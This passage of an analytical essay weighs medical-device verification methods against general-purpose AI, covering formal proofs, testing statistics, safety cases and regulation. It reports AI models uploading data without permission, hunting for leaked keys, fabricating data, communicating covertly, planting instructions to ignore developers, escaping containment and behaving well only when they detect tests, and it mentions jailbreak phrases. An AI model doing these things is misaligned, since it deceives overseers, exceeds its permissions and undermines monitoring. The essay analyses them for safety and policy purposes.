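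The doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings by speaking, typing or connecting a glucose meter, and the software calculates the next dose using the doctor's rule. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* concludes from this document and a patent that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed procedure determines the dose.

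The FDA cleared the app based on its similarity to an older insulin system, d-Nav. The clearance summary marks clinical studies "not applicable". The company supplied software documents and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the app's critical tasks. This evidence may seem thin, because the FDA lists advice on adjusting insulin as an example of a function with serious consequences. It is easier to defend if the language model cannot affect the dosing rule, because engineers can test a fixed calculation or even prove it correct.

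The model could still cause a wrong dose by passing on a wrong number. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the app records 150, the dose could be too high even if the calculation is correct. This is the spoken equivalent of the pump that turned 100.1 into 1001. Reading the number back would catch many such errors, but only if the patient listens and corrects them. The summary gives no error rate for spoken readings.

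UpDoc also has an approved change plan, which requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan allows new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, and new ways to enter data, including voice commands. The changes listed in the FDA's summary do not include updating or replacing a language model. If UpDoc's model comes from another company and that company changes it, the plan may not cover the change, and UpDoc would have to work out whether it needs a new clearance.

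## What carries over to general-purpose models

UpDoc's maker appears to have limited its language model to handling the conversation and kept it separate from the dosing rule. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot limit it this way, because customers will use it for purposes the developer never considered. Seven conditions made it practical to verify medical devices, and general-purpose models meet only some of them.

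### Which conditions still hold

A pump's stated use determines what its maker must test and what counts as a failure, but a general-purpose model has no stated use. A company that builds a product on the model can specify one, but the company's evidence then applies only to that product.

A pump also has limited inputs. The one in the PVS study could display about 3,000 values, so a test could cover them all. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>400</sup> possible forms, and even without the nonsense, far too many remain to test. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, also takes in web pages and files that its user has never read. A product can offer fixed choices instead of free text, but it then loses much of what makes a language model useful.

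Engineers can specify some narrow properties. For example, they can require that an agent never make a payment without its user's approval, and then check the software that enforces this. Nobody has written a specification for good advice in general. Restricting a model to a narrower use helps engineers write one only where experts agree on the right answer.

Developers keep lists of hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the "catastrophic" risks defined in California law and the "systemic" risks in the EU's AI Act. A pump maker traces each harm back to particular causes, such as an air bubble or a worn battery, and adds a control for each. With a general-purpose model, too many routes lead to the same harm for anyone to trace them all, though a narrower use would leave fewer. This condition therefore holds only in part.

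Some medical devices can fall back to a safe state, as when a radiotherapy machine turns off its beam. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, although declining could endanger someone describing a heart attack. An agent may have no safe state halfway through a task, for example after it has deleted old records but before it has written the new ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent can take many actions in 35 seconds, and stopping it does not retrieve data it has already sent out. Developers could give agents a safe state by limiting them to actions that someone can undo and requiring approval for the rest.

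Changes to a general-purpose model are easier to control in one respect, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace every copy at once, while a pump maker has to wait for hospitals to install an update. But retraining can alter any of the model's answers, so evidence about one version is weak evidence about the next. Companies that build on the model may also not control when it changes.

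The last condition, reporting of failures, is mostly missing. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said that the AI industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Narrowing a model's use solves this only if it brings the product under an existing regulator such as the FDA.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

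Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proof to AI systems that act in the wider world. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

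The proof about vancomycin doses has this form on a small scale. Its world model is a set of equations for how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and its specification is a limit on the drug's concentration. Nobody has to understand how the network chooses a dose, as long as the verifier can show that the dose is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss serious failures. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory more strongly than it supports proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin, and they know what the bridge is for.

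Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. Most of the proofs about medical devices use level 3 specifications, which are hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice harms someone depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs.

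On the separate scale for world models, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have audited, and level 4 is a model that someone has proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. The guard around an insulin network is a modest example of level 5, since it never orders a dose above its limit, whatever the network or the patient does.

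### Objections and replies

Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that only measurement can show whether the symbols match the world. Engineers have not proved that a self-driving car will never crash, although such a proof would be very valuable. Advocates reply that engineers seldom design systems to be easy to verify, and that proofs used to take too much work. That may explain the lack of proofs about software, but making proofs easier to produce does not make a model of traffic more accurate.

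Dalrymple and colleagues would include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is 0.001 and an agent takes 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million, and evidence for that figure.

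Such evidence can be a long way off in biology. One proposal is to verify that an AI system never helps make a dangerous molecule. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this "wildly past the state of the art", because biologists still do not know what much of human RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

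People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier could check them all. The work on number entry did this on a small scale by letting the user press any key at any time. The method works for a pump because most key sequences are harmless. If a chatbot's world model let users do anything with an answer, the verifier would reject almost every answer because it could lead to harm. To avoid this, someone would have to rule out some behaviours as unrealistic, and the guarantee would then depend on that judgement.

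Another reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world accurately. But a world model could be accurate enough for an attacker, who needs only one plan that works, and still not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions. They say a world model makes these assumptions explicit, but it can do so only for the ones its developers know about.

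More recent work tries to learn world models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a simplified symbolic model alongside its predictive one and measure the error in the simplification. The paper is a proposal, though it cites early results for parts of the plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not make a world model safe. An error in what the agent observes or remembers can still lead to a dangerous decision, as a drifting glucose sensor could in an artificial pancreas.

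### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple launched to develop these ideas. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

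ARIA changed the plan because AI advanced faster than it had expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. It moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leader at the time said ARIA would probably have chosen none of the teams competing for the training work, because general AI models would soon have many of the same abilities.

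The agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects that share £22 million and will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents. Ammann still lists medical-device controllers among possible later applications.

This shift moves the programme to where the objections are weakest, because the behaviour of software depends far less on biology or human psychology than the effects of advice do. But the original claim, that proof can make general-purpose AI safe in the physical world, remains largely untested.

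### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a small program can check each step, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The checker rejects an invalid proof, whether it results from a mistake or an attempt to cheat, unless the checker itself has a bug.

Proofs about ordinary software have been valuable where companies could afford them. Malhotra and colleagues report that developers of the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro replaced unit testing with proof, and say they have found no faults since the line opened in 1998. Formal analysis of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe found five timing faults before launch, and a fault of the same kind later interrupted its work in flight. According to Ammann, verified components in a US military research programme also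 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter.

Most companies have been unable to follow these examples because the effort of proving software correct has usually grown too quickly with its size. If AI removes that obstacle, a pump maker could prove its number-entry code correct again after every update. A language model developer could do the same for the conventional software that controls what the model can access.

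AI agents also produce more software to check. Ammann says they can write more in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Claude Opus 4.6 recreated a 16,000-line biology toolkit that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody can read code carefully at that rate, so proof may become necessary to keep up.

The specification becomes the weak point. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write a program that removes duplicates from a patient's medication list, and to prove it correct. The specification requires that no name appear twice in the result. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this, so the hospital adds a requirement that every name in the original list appear in the result. The AI then writes a sensible program and proves it correct. But if the list contains both "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", which are two names for the same drug, the program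 keeps both, and a nurse who gave both could double the dose.

The first mistake is easy to find, because anyone who runs the program sees an empty list. Finding the second takes knowledge of drugs. An AI system might well have that knowledge and could suggest the missing rule, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what the hospital needs. A proof checker cannot do this step, which is called validation.

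Ammann expects people to spend more of their time on this work as AI takes over the proofs, and ARIA is paying for tools to help them. Such a tool might show a doctor unusual cases that the specification allows, so that the doctor can judge whether each is acceptable. This is promising because an engineer who saw "100.1 becomes 1001" would probably object. But if the tool shows only ten cases out of millions, it has to pick ones that reveal mistakes in the specification.

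### What proof could have done about six incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in ways it did not intend. The descriptions below come from Fried and Sabin. The last column is a judgement about whether a proof about the surrounding software could have prevented each incident.

| What the models did | Could a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking | Yes, if it showed that data could go only to approved addresses |
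| Uploaded a workbook to public hosts so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files | Yes, for the same reason |
| Searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up earnings data | Partly: it could have blocked the search and the accounts, but not the invented data |
| Used an internal software store as a message board between separate training samples | Only if the engineers had treated the store as a way to communicate |
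| Put instructions to ignore developers into summaries written for their own later use | Probably not, because the summaries are ordinary text |
| Concealed mistakes and invented missing data during training | No |

The message board resembles the Therac-25's shared variables, which let separate tasks affect each other in ways nobody had planned. Engineers could have correctly proved that the training samples had no network connection to one another, but the samples would still have communicated through the message board.

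A verified barrier also restricts useful work. An agent that can reach only approved addresses cannot do open-ended research on the web, so developers may widen the list until it no longer protects much. No barrier can ensure that the agent's answers are honest, either. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software for similar reasons, but not as a replacement for work on making the models themselves safe.

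### How much testing can show

Where nobody can write a specification, developers have to rely on tests. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

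Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and someone has to judge every answer. Even a rate of 1 in a million allows 100 failures a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

The trials must be independent and must all use the same version of the model. Thirty variants of each of 1,000 questions are not 30,000 independent trials, since a model that answers one variant of a question correctly will probably answer the others correctly too.

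The trials must also reflect real use. Dong and colleagues call the description of how people will use a system its operational profile. They note that testing based on this profile is well established for conventional software and supported by industry standards, but was still at an early stage for learned components when they wrote. If 1% of 30,000 test questions are in Spanish, only 300 trials cover Spanish speakers, and a perfect score on those 300 shows only that the failure rate for Spanish speakers is below 1%.

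A pump maker can estimate this profile by watching nurses. The developer of a general-purpose model can sample real conversations, but people find new uses for the model after the sample. People may also change their habits because the model performs well. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would make a record of a million safe miles less reassuring.

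Adversarial users cause a bigger problem. Suppose one request in a million happens to contain a phrase that makes a model give instructions for a weapon. A test of 30,000 random requests would miss the phrase 97% of the time. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, attackers can put it in every request, and the model will then fail on nearly all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

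Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Red-teaming is better than random testing at finding such phrases, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to it, because red-teamers do not choose requests the way ordinary users or future attackers will. If 100 experts find nothing in a month, nobody can calculate the chance that the next one will succeed.

A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 trials, only the remaining 3,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no such evidence. The testers cannot make this correction, because they do not know which tests the model recognised. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic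 limit on any safety argument that depends on tests alone.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by replaying real requests, and they can review a sample of the model's work in actual use. The review gives direct evidence, but only after people have received the answers. Medical devices seldom raise the problem of a model recognizing a test. The Epic Sepsis Model's overly favorable results came from the design of the test, which researchers could correct.

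### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough for a general-purpose model, so developers have begun to combine several kinds in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts these with the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish. A framework sets out a company's policies for managing risk, while a safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough. Developers could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, and regulators could use it to check compliance.

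In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each more capable model behaves in new and complex ways.

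It is easiest to see how such a case could work for containment. Its main claim might be that no model in training can affect computers outside the company. Three further claims could support it:

1. The training computers have no route to the internet.
2. If a route appears, a monitor detects any use of it.
3. The company can stop the model before it does damage.

Engineers might prove the first claim for the network's configuration. They would have to test the second, perhaps by having another model try to get out unnoticed. The third depends on how fast a model can act, and 35 seconds may be too slow. Setting out the argument this way, much as the Seattle engineers did for their neutron therapy machine, shows which claim has the weakest evidence.

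This claim was false at OpenAI in 2026. Fried and Sabin report that models in a test gained internet access, exploited weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached a limited amount of private data. Many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented such incidents, so a reviewer who asked for evidence of the first claim might have found the problem.

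But the record of medical devices gives reasons for caution about safety cases. The Ivenix pump had a long safety case and was still recalled repeatedly, and the FDA's trial of safety cases did not show whether they made pumps safer. The FDA's reviewers at least had no stake in selling the pumps. When a company reviews its own safety case while competitors are catching up, its reviewers face the kind of pressure that may have led AECL to assure hospitals that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone.

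### Incident reports without a regulator

OpenAI has also set up a process for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin report that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer.

These deadlines are similar to the FDA's 10 working days for reporting a correction, but OpenAI sets its own and decides which cases qualify. It disclosed the earliest of the six incidents about 11 months after it happened in October 2025. Employees who disagree with a decision can appeal to senior management, but not to anyone outside the company. Other developers can disclose less, and a company that reports more incidents than its rivals may look less safe when it is only more open. A law requiring every developer to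 report incidents would reduce that disadvantage.

Such a duty should also cover the information that MAUDE lacks. Reports would be much more useful if they included the model version, the number of similar tasks the model had performed, and logs that outside investigators could examine. AI developers already hold most of this information, because their models usually run on computers they control. Defining an incident would be harder, because a wrong answer is often not clearly a malfunction. The duty could start with events that are easier to recognise, such as unauthorised access to another system.

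### Should AI have its own FDA?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each set up a body in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Separately, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

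None of the three was law in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Supporters of a regulator argue that companies should not judge the safety of their own products. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Companies cannot sell a drug without figures on its safety, and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks the law should likewise ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds (*Provably Safe AI*, talk). OpenAI, too, wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

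Researchers can study the Ivenix pump's failures because the law requires its manufacturer to report them. The Epic Sepsis Model had no such oversight, and its failures became known only because outside researchers checked.

One argument against an FDA for AI is that the FDA weighs a product's benefits and risks for a stated use. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and a regulator could not establish that it is "safe and effective" without one. The regulator could avoid this problem by assessing only whether the model makes a few severe harms more likely, such as attacks on computer networks. Existing regulators would remain responsible for particular uses, so the FDA would still review a chatbot that adjusts insulin.

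Tegmark's proposal has a related difficulty. Drug companies get their figures from trials on patients who resemble future patients, so the figures are roughly right for those future patients. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a comparable figure for a general-purpose model with adversarial users, so a strict requirement would effectively ban such models until someone did. Tegmark might accept that, but other supporters of regulation might not.

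Review before release misses a great deal. Even devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review often have serious recalls later, so the agency's powers after approval matter too. An AI regulator would need similar powers to demand corrections and, if necessary, withdraw a model. Withdrawal is easy when the developer runs the model, but nearly impossible once people have downloaded copies.

Approval at release may also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing, whereas a pump on a test bench cannot harm a patient. A regulator that acted only at release would not have reviewed that test. Evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might have seen the risk earlier. Requiring an approved safety case before training continues might also have revealed it earlier.

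Companies could also shape the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make blocking the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A regulator would also depend on companies for information, as the FDA does for recalls.

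Capture is a risk even without a regulator, because companies then write all the rules themselves. The better protection is to give outsiders enough information to check the regulator's decisions. For each model, the regulator could publish the claims in its safety case, the type of evidence for each claim, and the number of trials behind any failure rate. It would have to keep some details secret, such as a phrase that unlocks dangerous instructions, but the number of trials would not help an attacker.
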